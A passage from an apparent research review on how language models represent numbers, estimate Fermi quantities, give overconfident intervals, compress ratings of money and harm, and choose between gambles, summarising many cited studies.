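| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 99.9% | – | – |

Llama was the only one of the two main models with a Weber fraction in the human range, but it resembled people only loosely. If noise on a logarithmic scale were its only source of error, a Weber fraction of 0.20 would make Llama right about 57 percent of the time when the amounts differed by 5 percent, and almost always when one was three times the other. Its actual accuracy rose only from 75 to 89 percent. Many of its errors must have another source, such as failing to work out that three dozen is 36.

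Mistral scored 50 percent on digits because it always chose the option in the same position. With different prompts elsewhere in the study, both main models got more than 97 percent of digit comparisons right, so the question format probably caused the failure. Both models were at chance on durations and distances, even though their hidden states were spaced logarithmically. They may have had trouble converting units, but Cacioli didn't run a planned check with all amounts in one unit.

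He also tested whether the spacing affects answers, by shifting hidden states along a direction that a probe had linked to size. In layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was fairly weak, this changed the model's preference between the two answers about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. In layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, it changed the preference only 1.2 times as much. The two figures were much closer in Mistral, at 2.9 and 2.3 times. The probe had 4,096 weights to fit only 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The later layers may use size in a way that this test can't detect.

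Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap when they asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. In seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes identified the larger number from the hidden states 93 to 99 percent of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time. The comparison favors the probes, which were trained on the task, while the models saw just one example. Training on the same kind of question taught the models to use the information already in their hidden states and raised their average accuracy to 92 percent.

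### Evidence from larger models

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 94 percent of these mixed-notation questions correctly, but Yuchi and colleagues had no access to its hidden states. The largest models researchers have probed are open. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and found individual neurons in every one that closely tracked the size of numbers. When they selected neurons by linear correlation, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rose or fell with size. A more flexible criterion also identified neurons that responded most to a particular middle value. In several model families, many of these neurons responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they weren't just detecting a token.

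Fu and colleagues could read the last digit almost perfectly in models with up to 671 billion parameters. This result shows that larger models also represent numbers in detail, but it doesn't establish how those models space numbers of different sizes. The direct evidence for logarithmic spacing comes from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Why compressed spacing need not compress judgments

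As with people, logarithmic spacing alone doesn't explain why a model would rate a thousandfold larger harm as only slightly worse, because the model can convert positions on the logarithmic scale back into numbers. If those positions were noisy, shrinkage toward the model's prior expectations could compress its answers, but the noise in small models can be tiny. On simple prompts, a probe by Yuchi and colleagues recovered numbers from Mistral 7B with a typical error of 2.3 percent, or about 0.01 orders of magnitude. If a model's prior expectations had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the best estimate would give such a precise reading a weight above 0.999.

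The noise may be greater in ordinary text. On scientific papers, the probe's typical error was 19 percent, and it explained only about half of the variation in the numbers' logarithms. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that models may represent different kinds of numbers in different ways, which a single linear probe would miss.

Compression could also arise later, when a model forms its response, as it seems to in people who read a wage correctly but aren't sure how much work to do for it. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports that a probe can recover the order of magnitude of a model's numerical prediction before the model writes any digits. Researchers could use this kind of probe to check whether an estimate is already compressed at that point.

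To test whether the spacing of numbers inside a model affects its estimates or ratings, researchers would have to change that spacing and see whether the elasticity of the estimates or ratings changed too. Cacioli's intervention measured only which amount the model chose as larger. That choice can't settle the question, because linear and logarithmic scales put numbers in the same order.

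## How well language models estimate unknown quantities

A language model that reads numbers accurately may still be bad at estimating quantities it has not been given. Researchers test this with Fermi problems, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, which people usually solve by multiplying rough guesses about simpler quantities.

### Scoring an estimate

The usual score is the signed error in orders of magnitude:

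error = log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value)

The error is the base-10 logarithm of the answer divided by the true value. If the true value is 10¹³ pennies, an answer of 10¹¹ has an error of −2, and an answer of 3 × 10¹³ has an error of +0.48. Answers that are too high or too low by the same factor have errors of the same size. This isn't true of percentage errors, since an answer 100 times too low is off by 99 percent and one 100 times too high is off by 9,900 percent.

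Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, scored 2.51 million answers this way. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered the 529 questions of a public benchmark called realFP. The researchers counted an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if it was off by at most 0.5 orders of magnitude in either direction, a factor of about 3.2. Depending on the model, 12 to 34 percent of single answers met this standard, and 30 to 63 percent were off by more than a factor of 100. One was off by 142 orders of magnitude. To keep such answers from dominating the averages, the researchers counted any error above five orders of magnitude as five, and the average errors below use this cap.

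The researchers switched off the models' thinking modes and asked for the final number before the reasoning. A model that followed this format could not use its written reasoning to reach the number, so these results mostly describe first guesses.

### Compression toward a few million

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. For each model, Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line to its errors against the logarithm of the true value, leaving out 43 questions with true values above 10¹⁵ or below 10⁻¹⁵. For each additional OOM of true size, the error fell by 0.21 to 0.48 OOM, depending on the model, so the estimates rose by only 0.52 to 0.79 OOM (their elasticity). The median model's line crossed zero error at a true value of about 2 million (10⁶·³).

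A true value of 10¹⁰ is 3.7 OOMs above that crossing point. With the shallowest slope, the error is −0.21 × 3.7 = −0.78 OOMs, so the estimate is about 6 times too low. With the steepest slope, the error is −0.48 × 3.7 = −1.78 OOMs, so the estimate is about 60 times too low.

This calculation assumes every model's line crosses at the same point, but the lines cross at different points. If we use each model's own line instead, the median estimate is about 15 times too low, and the lowest, from OLMo 2 7B, is about 117 times too low. Mistral 7B's line gives an estimate 17 times too high, but that line fits Mistral's answers poorly, and on average even Mistral underestimated quantities above 10⁹.

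The table shows five of the models. Its last column comes from a second set of 500 questions, written for the Science Olympiad, an American school competition.

| Model | Within half an OOM | Off by more than 100 times | Elasticity, realFP | Elasticity, Science Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 63% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19% | 46% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27% | 36% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
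| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 34% | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 31% | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Compression nearly disappeared on the Science Olympiad questions for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6 27B, which also had the smallest average errors on those questions. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, since a model with better information should pull its guesses less toward a typical value, but the experiment doesn't show that shrinkage is the cause.

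Mistakes in the answer key could also create some apparent compression. If the key's value is far too high, a correct estimate looks like an underestimate of a large quantity. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 questions where the models agreed with one another but not with the key. These questions make up only 5.5 percent of the benchmark, so such mistakes probably explain little of the slope.

Compression accounts for a small part of the models' error. Most of the error depends on what the question is about rather than on how large the answer is. The linear trend explains a median of 17 percent of the variance in the errors that a model repeats whenever it answers the same question. Removing the trend would lower the standard deviation of these repeated errors only from about 2.6 OOMs to about 2.4.

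### Why averaging barely helps

Asking a model the same question many times and averaging the answers seems like an easy way to improve an estimate. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so averaging 30 answers should reduce it by 82 percent compared with a single answer. For Fermi problems, it makes sense to average the logarithms so that one enormous answer doesn't swamp the rest.

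Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error that it repeats every time it answers this question, and u is the part that changes from one try to the next. Averaging leaves μ and c as they were and shrinks only u. If c has variance A across questions and u has variance B, the expected squared error of an average of N answers is

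μ² + A + B/N

In the median model, A made up 90.6 percent of A + B. If μ is zero and A + B is 1, one answer has an expected squared error of 1, and the average of 30 answers has an expected squared error of 0.906 + 0.094/30 = 0.909. The typical error, which is the square root of this, falls from 1 to 0.953, or by less than 5 percent. Averaging 30 answers from the same model therefore reduces the expected squared error only as much as averaging 1/0.909 = 1.10 answers with fully independent errors would.

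Averaging 30 answers reduced the capped average error even less, by a median of 1.7 percent and at most 5.4 percent. If the answers to each question had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

A model's repeated answers to a question did not influence one another. Knowing that one was above the model's usual answer barely helped predict whether the next would be. Averaging failed because the usual answer was itself wrong. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, didn't help either. In four models, this spread the answers out about four times as much but changed the error of the average by about 1 percent at most.

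Averaging a model's answers helps when little of its error repeats from one answer to the next. In a small test with 15 questions about objects in containers, repeated error made up only 19 percent of the variance for gpt-oss-20b, and averaging 30 answers reduced its error by 22 percent.

### Debate and mixed teams

In another experiment, copies of the same model answered a question, saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. In teams of five, the typical spread of answers fell by 93 percent, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. The average error was 2.281 orders of magnitude for one copy, 2.251 for the average of five copies and 2.233 after the revisions. The whole procedure reduced the average error by about 2 percent and required 15 answers instead of one.

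This small gain in accuracy seems to have come from revising answers, and debate may have had little to do with it. Copies that revised without seeing anyone else's answers improved at least as much, but their answers moved further apart, whereas seeing other answers made the copies agree. A software fault caused some copies to see misread versions of their teammates' numbers, but the results were much the same without the affected teams.

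Different models' errors were also strongly related. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the compression trend and limited the influence of extreme questions, two models' errors on the same questions still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Similar training text or badly worded questions could produce this pattern. Errors in the answer key contribute, but removing all the flagged questions reduced the average size of the shared error by only about 5 percent.

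Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasts. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something happens that nobody could have foreseen. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the models share a bias, but it does make their agreement weak evidence that an answer is right.

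Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than the average for teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixed teams did significantly better than a team of copies of the best model, gpt-oss-20b. A mixed team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were, and hardly at all on how much their errors differed.

Combining estimates from several models may work better when we know how well each model has done in the past. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used 160 resolved yes-or-no questions to set each model's weight. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than simple averages and any single model's forecasts. The method has not been shown to work for Fermi problems, where the answer is a magnitude rather than a probability.

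### Recalibration and prompts

Known answers can also help to correct a single model. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted the line

log₁₀(true value) = a + b × (average log₁₀ estimate)

on nine tenths of the questions and used it to adjust the estimates for the rest. With this correction, an average of 30 answers had a median of 4.3 percent less error than one uncorrected answer, compared with 1.5 percent without the correction. The gain came from removing μ, the model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low. The errors specific to each question remained.

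Although the estimates were compressed toward 10⁶, b was below 1, so the best correction pulled them even closer together. Very high estimates were often mistakes rather than signs of very large quantities, and stretching the estimates to undo the compression would have made those mistakes worse. Estimates can be compressed relative to the true values and still be too spread out for how little information they give about those values.

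Changing the prompt reduced error more than averaging did. Six models answered with both a short prompt and a longer one that included instructions to break the quantity into factors, give each factor a unit and keep track of powers of ten. The longer prompt reduced their average error by 0.20 orders of magnitude, or about 8 percent, even though both prompts called for the final number first.

Other prompts were less successful:

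- Giving five models different methods, such as comparing the quantity with a familiar one or setting upper and lower bounds, reduced the team's error by 4.6 percent. The researchers had tested six changes to the prompts, and after they corrected for this, the improvement was no longer statistically significant.
- Having models list factors for a calculator to multiply increased the average error by 0.54 OOM. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 percent.
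- Adding a list of reference values, such as the world's population, to the calculator prompt increased the error by another 0.28 OOM.

Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that a calculator can't help when the factors are wrong, and that a product of several bad factors can be further off than a single bad guess. The calculator prompt also made models commit to their factors before writing any reasoning, so it is a poor test of how well models estimate when they reason first and then use a calculator.

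In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash for five weighted estimates in a single reply. Most of the tasks involved probabilities. The method did not reliably improve the models' judgments. In a later experiment, asking for weights increased the average error on problems with a correct probability by 2.75 percentage points.

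### Intervals that are too narrow

An unreliable estimate can still be useful if it comes with a range that accurately reflects its uncertainty. If a model gives 99 percent intervals for many questions, about 99 percent of the intervals should contain the true answer. The share that do is called coverage.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of Science Olympiad questions that tests how often models' intervals contain the true value. Models answer with a lower and an upper power of ten. In the main tests, 99 percent intervals from GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a low-cost version of Grok contained the true value only about 65 percent of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often the intervals were right. GPT-4o mini's 90 percent intervals contained the true value 63 percent of the time, its 95 percent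 intervals 59 percent and its 99 percent intervals 64 percent.

GPT-4o mini's 99 percent intervals missed the truth 36 percent of the time, by an average of about three OOMs. This average can be worked out from the benchmark's penalty, which is the interval's width in OOMs plus 200 times its distance from the truth. The average penalty was 238, so the average distance was nearly 1.2 OOMs, counting zero for every interval that contained the truth. Dividing that distance by the 36 percent of intervals that missed gives about three OOMs.

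Epstein and colleagues suggest that coverage stays flat because a model has a reasonable probability distribution for the answer but uses only a random slice of it each time. Suppose each slice contains 65 percent of the total probability. A 90 percent interval for the slice then covers 0.90 × 65 = 58.5 percent of the full distribution, a 99 percent interval covers 0.99 × 65 ≈ 64 percent, and no interval for the slice can cover more than 65 percent.

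Some evidence supports the idea that models leave out uncertainty they could report. When the researchers built intervals directly from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini assigned to different powers of ten as its answer, coverage rose to 85, 89 and 90 percent for the three confidence levels. But 90 percent is still well short of the highest level, 99 percent, so unreported uncertainty can't fully explain the shortfall unless this method also fails to capture the full distribution.

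If the hypothesis is right and the slices vary at random, asking a model for a 90 percent interval many times should make it possible to recover the right interval. Its lower end would be the 5th percentile of the lower ends the model gave, and its upper end would be the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove mathematically that this works but don't report testing it.

They did test conformal prediction, which widens a model's intervals according to how far it has missed in the past. It works as follows:

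1. Ask the model for intervals on questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the truth lies outside the interval, using a negative number if it lies inside.
3. Sort these distances from lowest to highest. With 500 questions and a target of 99 percent, take the 496th.
4. Extend both ends of every new interval by that distance.

This brought coverage close to the target for all three models and reduced the average penalty for 99 percent intervals by 59 percent. The method doesn't require knowing why the model is overconfident, but it does require new questions to resemble the old ones. It also guarantees coverage only on average, so intervals may be much too wide for easy questions and still too narrow for hard ones.

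### Results from more capable models

Recent frontier models also give intervals that are too narrow, but there is much less reason to think they compress their estimates as strongly as small models do.

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 five Fermi problems, 30 times each, and let the models reason before answering. Every model's median answer to every question was within a factor of 2.4 of the truth. One question was how much it would cost to rebuild New York's subway, and the reference answer was $450 billion. For this question, the compression lines for small models, with the crossing point at 10⁶·³, predict estimates 13 to 370 times too low, while the three models' medians ranged from 1.6 times too low to 2.3 times too high. The contrast is large, but five questions are too few to estimate an elasticity, and the models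 may have seen these questions in training.

Averaging still helped little when a model's answers were mostly wrong in the same direction. Claude's answers about how much gasoline a car uses in its lifetime were off by an average of 88 percent, and the average of all 30 was off by 86 percent. Gemini's errors on the number of blood donations per day mostly canceled, so averaging reduced the error from 17 to 1 percent. Brenne and Meske averaged the dollar amounts rather than their logarithms, so a few huge answers raised Gemini's average for the subway to about 400 percent above the true value, while the median was only 133 percent above it.

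*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested language models' intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the annual shortfall in silver supply. Eleven models could search news articles before answering. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for statistics about health, personality and jobs.

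| Study | Questions | Confidence requested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Fermi problems | 99% | about 65% |
| Brenne and Meske | 5 Fermi problems | 90% | 58–81% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 1,000 forecasts | 90% | 62–79% |
| Hobor and colleagues | 400 population statistics | 95% | 9–44% |

The very low coverage in the last row may partly reflect the wording of the questions. In one example, Hobor and colleagues ask for a "95% confidence interval" around a percentage. A model could take this to mean the sampling error of a survey, which is often much smaller than the model's own uncertainty. The best models' estimates were fairly accurate, with median errors of 16 to 24 percent, or about a tenth of an OOM, but their intervals were even narrower than these errors.

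Making accurate point estimates and giving well-calibrated intervals seem to require different abilities. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) found only a weak relationship between models' confidence and their accuracy. The models' estimates of unfamiliar statistics were about as accurate as estimates based on five random data points from the relevant population.

Letting models reason longer doesn't consistently improve their estimates. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, going from low to high reasoning effort raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5's 90 percent intervals from 65 to 73 percent, but GPT-5.1's coverage stayed between 76 and 78 percent. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort roughly halved GPT-5.2's median error, from 71 to 37 percent, but didn't consistently help across models. Applying their conformal correction to the models' intervals brought coverage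 close to 95 percent for most combinations of model and topic.

Frontier models respond somewhat to the confidence level requested. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider intervals when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 95 percent confidence instead of 80 percent, though not wide enough. Specifying a level also helps. GPT-5.4's intervals contained the true value 75 percent of the time when the prompt specified 90 percent confidence and 68 percent of the time when it gave no level.

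Most models' intervals contained the truth more than 80 percent of the time when the answer was between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of the time when it was above 100,000. A model's stated range therefore deserves less trust for large quantities. The drop isn't evidence of compression, because coverage doesn't distinguish intervals that are too low from intervals that are too high. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had better coverage than their predecessors, so later models may do better than these figures suggest.

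## How language models weigh amounts and probabilities

A language model can have exact figures for the size of two harms and still rate the far larger one as only slightly worse. Such ratings have no correct answers, so researchers examine how much they change with the amount, and whether a model's ratings, choices and bids are consistent with one another.

### Rating outcomes one at a time

Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg tested ten models for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. Nine were chat models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tenth was Llama 3.1 405B before the training that turns a model into an assistant. The models read about a game with a 50 percent chance of winning (or losing) an amount between £0.20 and £12, and rated how that win or loss would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Each chat model did the task 30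 times. Each time, it rated 20 gains and 20 losses twice, with every question in a separate prompt.

The researchers then fitted a power curve to the ratings:

rating = β × amount^ρ

Here β is the rating for £1 and ρ is the elasticity. In the chat models, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, and in the tenth model it was about 0.07. If ρ is 0.2, a sum 60 times as large gets a rating only 60^0.2 = 2.3 times as high. GPT-4o mini hardly distinguished the amounts. It rated a £1 gain at about 48 out of 50, and with its ρ of 0.03, a gain 60 times as large would be rated only 13 percent higher. The standard estimate of ρ for people is 0.88, but that comes from choices between gambles, so it isn't directly comparable.

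Eight of the nine chat models also rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of up to £2 about four times as strongly as losses of the same size. People rate gains and losses about equally in this task. The model without assistant training also rated gains more strongly, so assistant training is unlikely to be the whole cause. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may learn the pattern from ordinary text, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones.

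### Rating outcomes together

Two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, also rated the outcomes under two other conditions. In one, each prompt included the model's earlier questions and answers. In the other, a single prompt listed all 40 outcomes.

| Model | Condition | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Rating of a £12 gain divided by rating of a £0.20 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | One at a time | 0.20 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
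| Kimi K2.5 | Earlier answers in view | 0.56 | 0.53 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All together | 0.96 | 0.87 | 51 |
| GPT-5 nano | One at a time | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | Earlier answers in view | 0.34 | 0.45 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | All together | 0.98 | 0.98 | 55 |

At an exponent of 0.95, which is typical of the ratings made together, a 60-fold difference in money becomes a 49-fold difference in ratings. The same shift appeared in a second study, which used stock prices that had moved by 0.2 to 12 percent. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for ratings made separately and rose to 0.98 or 0.99 for ratings made together.

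This resembles what happens when people see two music dictionaries side by side. However, GPT-5 nano's result was near-perfect partly because it returned the amount itself as the rating, such as 12 for a £12 gain, in 25 of its 30 runs with the full list of winnings and losses. Kimi didn't do this, so its ratings are better evidence that comparison helps.

The full list also changed the format of the answers, which could have encouraged the models to spread their ratings out. But the exponents also rose when models answered one question at a time and could see their earlier answers, so the format can't explain the whole increase. Runs in that condition varied a lot around the averages, with some close to linear and others close to a step.

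### Choices between gambles

The chat models also chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble over the same range of money. Most of them followed expected value fairly closely, although their isolated ratings did not. Five models, including Kimi and GPT-5 nano, took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10 percent of the time when it had the lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 84 and 11 percent of the time, respectively. GPT-4o mini distinguished the two cases much less, taking the gamble 83 and 54 percent of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled in either case.

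If GPT-5 nano had chosen according to its isolated ratings, it would have turned down very good gambles. With its exponent of 0.16 for gains, a sure amount x is as attractive as a 50 percent chance of £12 when

x^0.16 = 0.5 × 12^0.16

which gives x = £0.16. The gamble is worth £6 on average, so the model should have preferred 20 pence to it. In fact GPT-5 nano took the gamble in 99.9 percent of the trials in which it had the higher expected value. It is a reasoning model, meaning that OpenAI trained it to work through a problem before answering. The ability to calculate evidently doesn't prevent compressed ratings when the question gives the model nothing to calculate.

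These results don't prove that models use different values when rating and choosing, because a choice always involves comparing at least two outcomes. Marks and Vollberg found no robust evidence that a model's own ratings explained its choices better than the amounts of money did.

Including earlier answers in the prompt improved Kimi's ratings but made its choices worse. It took the gamble with the higher expected value 74 percent of the time, down from 94 percent, and the gamble with the lower expected value 26 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. The earlier answers included both choices and ratings, and either could have caused the change.

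### Could the rating scale cause the compression?

A scale that stops at 50 can compress ratings by itself, but that limit can't fully explain the compression in Kimi's ratings. On Kimi's curve for isolated gains, £1 has a rating of about 18, so a proportional rating for £12 would be about 220. The same curve puts £0.20 at about 13 and £12 at only about 30, well below the limit.

Perhaps models leave that room for amounts they haven't seen. If 50 represents the joy of winning £1 million, a proportional rating for £12 would be 0.0006, which rounds to zero, so a compressed scale is a sensible way to fit both amounts. When a model is shown the whole list, it can tell that £12 is the largest amount, and Kimi's curve for gains in that condition puts £12 almost exactly at 50. Kimi wasn't just spacing the amounts by rank, since £2 is the tenth of the 20 amounts but got only about 18 percent of the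 maximum rating.

Marks and Vollberg point out that a symmetrical scale doesn't predict stronger ratings for gains than for losses. That is a good reason to think the asymmetry is real, but it is little evidence that the compression is. They didn't repeat the task with a wider or unlimited scale, which would be the obvious way to test this, so the low exponents may reflect how models use a rating scale as much as how they value money.

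### Scoring severity case by case

Someone who wants a model to score the severity of thousands of incidents may well send it one incident per prompt. If the scores behaved like isolated ratings with an exponent of 0.2, an incident that harmed 1,000 times as many people as another would score only four times as high. Five of the smaller incidents would then have a higher total score than the larger one, even though the larger one harmed 200 times as many people as all five combined.

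The scores could still put individual incidents in the right order. They would be much less suitable for adding up, averaging or dividing by cost, because these calculations only work if a score twice as high means twice as much harm. This extrapolates from ratings of small sums of money, and severity ratings might behave differently. But even a perfect judge could cover only two orders of magnitude on a whole-number scale from 1 to 100 if the scores were proportional to harm.

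Scores also depend on which scale the prompt specifies. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to rate 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. The prompts used 16 scales, which differed in range and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. When all scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, changing one of these features moved a score by about 0.10 on average and put about 20 percent of texts in a different category (low, middle or high).

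Toxicity scores were the least stable, with 29 to 40 percent of texts changing category. On a scale from −5 to 5, models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic", although 0 was the middle of the scale. A detailed scoring guide made almost no difference, but more reasoning effort made the scores of three open models slightly more stable.

Jo and colleagues didn't vary the size of a harm, but if scores are compressed, a shift of a tenth of the scale corresponds to a large difference in harm. At an elasticity of 0.2, a harm must be about 2.5 times as large (1.2⁵) to raise its score from 0.5 to 0.6. Switching to another scale could therefore change a score as much as multiplying the number of victims by 2.5.

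Scoring incidents together should make the scores more proportional, if the results for money carry over. But each score would then depend partly on the other incidents in the prompt, so scores from different batches might not be comparable.

### Reasoning and conversational models

Choices between gambles are easier to judge than ratings, because expected value provides a benchmark. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared how 20 models and 360 Americans chose between gambles, using variations of three basic pairs. They changed the order of the options, presented the amounts as gains or losses, and asked for different kinds of explanation. They measured how strongly each model's choices correlated with those of someone who always maximizes expected payoff.

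Among the best-known models, the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues think this is probably because they selected gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Even the conversational model closest to people had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's choices.

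Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. Asking for mathematics in the prompt was a poor substitute for this training. Most conversational models made choices closer to expected value when they had to explain their choice in one sentence, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reduced this gain.

The models also did worse when they had to infer the probabilities. For example, instead of reading that an option had a 75 percent chance of paying $100, a model might see a list of 20 past outcomes, 15 of which paid $100. The best-known reasoning models still mostly followed expected value, but conversational models and nearly all the open reasoning models moved much further away from it.

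Even a small reasoning model can follow expected value when the prompt states the odds. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, choices between a sure gain and a gamble. With its thinking mode on, the model switched between them almost exactly where their expected values were equal. Its fitted probability weights were close to the stated probabilities, without the strong inverted S that Tversky and Kahneman found in people, who overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

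When a prompt told Qwen3 to feel fear, the model lost this sensitivity and almost never gambled at any of the odds tested. This looks like an extreme form of probability neglect, but the model may have been acting out the requested role. When Tak and colleagues instead added a pattern associated with fear to the model's hidden states, it became more cautious but still responded to the expected payoff.

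### Unstable weighting curves

Researchers often summarize a model's risky choices with the parameters of prospect theory, such as γ, which is 1 when the decision weights equal the probabilities. Estimates of these parameters can change a lot with the details of the analysis.

Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of the theory to the same choices. In their main version, γ was 0.79 for people and between 0.80 and 0.89 for six of the seven best-known models, which suggests that people and these models weight probabilities similarly. In the other version, γ for people was 0.13, which means extreme distortion of probabilities. Both versions fit the choices about equally well.

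A fitted γ can also suggest a distortion that hardly shows up in the choices. All the best-known reasoning models stayed close to expected value, yet the fitted γ for GPT-5.1 was 0.81. For Olmo 3 32B Think it was 1.16, which implies the opposite distortion. Each curve reproduced its model's choices almost perfectly. There were only three basic pairs of gambles, so quite different curves can probably predict nearly the same choices.

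In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used more gambles. They gave seven models 35 pairs of gambles and collected 256 answers per pair from each model. They fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula, in which the weight of a small probability p is roughly p^γ. The table shows the weights that four of the fitted values of γ would give to small probabilities.

| Respondent | γ | Factor by which the weight falls when a small probability becomes ten times smaller |
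|---|---|---|
| People, from an earlier study | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.89 | 770 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.65 | 4,400 |

The results do not establish that GPT-5 mini practically ignores small risks. All four models met the researchers' standards for an acceptable fit, but the formula has no separate parameter for how consistently a model chooses, so random variation in its answers can distort the other parameters. The researchers also told GPT-5 mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values and switched off reasoning in the open models, so the results describe quick answers made without the models' most reliable method.

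The fitted curves changed again when Wang and colleagues replaced the percentages with words. They first found which probability each model associated with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", then used phrases that roughly matched the original odds. For most models, γ and the fitted aversion to losses changed substantially. The γ from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will treat a small risk in another.

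### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second and $8 on the third, and it keeps doubling after that. Each extra toss is half as likely but pays twice as much, so every possible ending adds $1 to the expected value:

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total is infinite, yet people usually offer only a small amount to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The models had to answer with just a number, and most had their reasoning modes switched off. At the higher of two temperature settings, 26 models gave a finite bid, and the median bid was $10. At the lower setting, 25 did, and the median was $20.

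Models might bid low because nobody could pay an unlimited prize, rather than because they neglect large prizes. A casino with about $1 million could cover only about 20 tosses, which would make the game worth about $21. But the models' answers to a shorter version of the game suggest that most of them hadn't reasoned this way.

The shorter version of the game stops after 20 tosses and has an expected value of $21. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models bid that amount. The original game never pays less than the shorter one and might pay more, so nobody should bid less for it. Yet the median bid for the original was $10, so at least 11 models must have bid more for the shorter game. Models apparently use the expected value when it is a manageable number, and something else when it is infinite.

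Language models also seem to treat other numbers in the prompt as targets. When Huang and colleagues told 28 models that they had either $100 or $10,000, 13 bid nearly all of it. With $10,000 to spend on 100 games, about half the models bid $100 per game, the most they could afford. Telling models to imagine they were human changed some of these patterns, but in about two thirds of cases the researchers classified the responses the same way.

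### Tests of scope neglect in models

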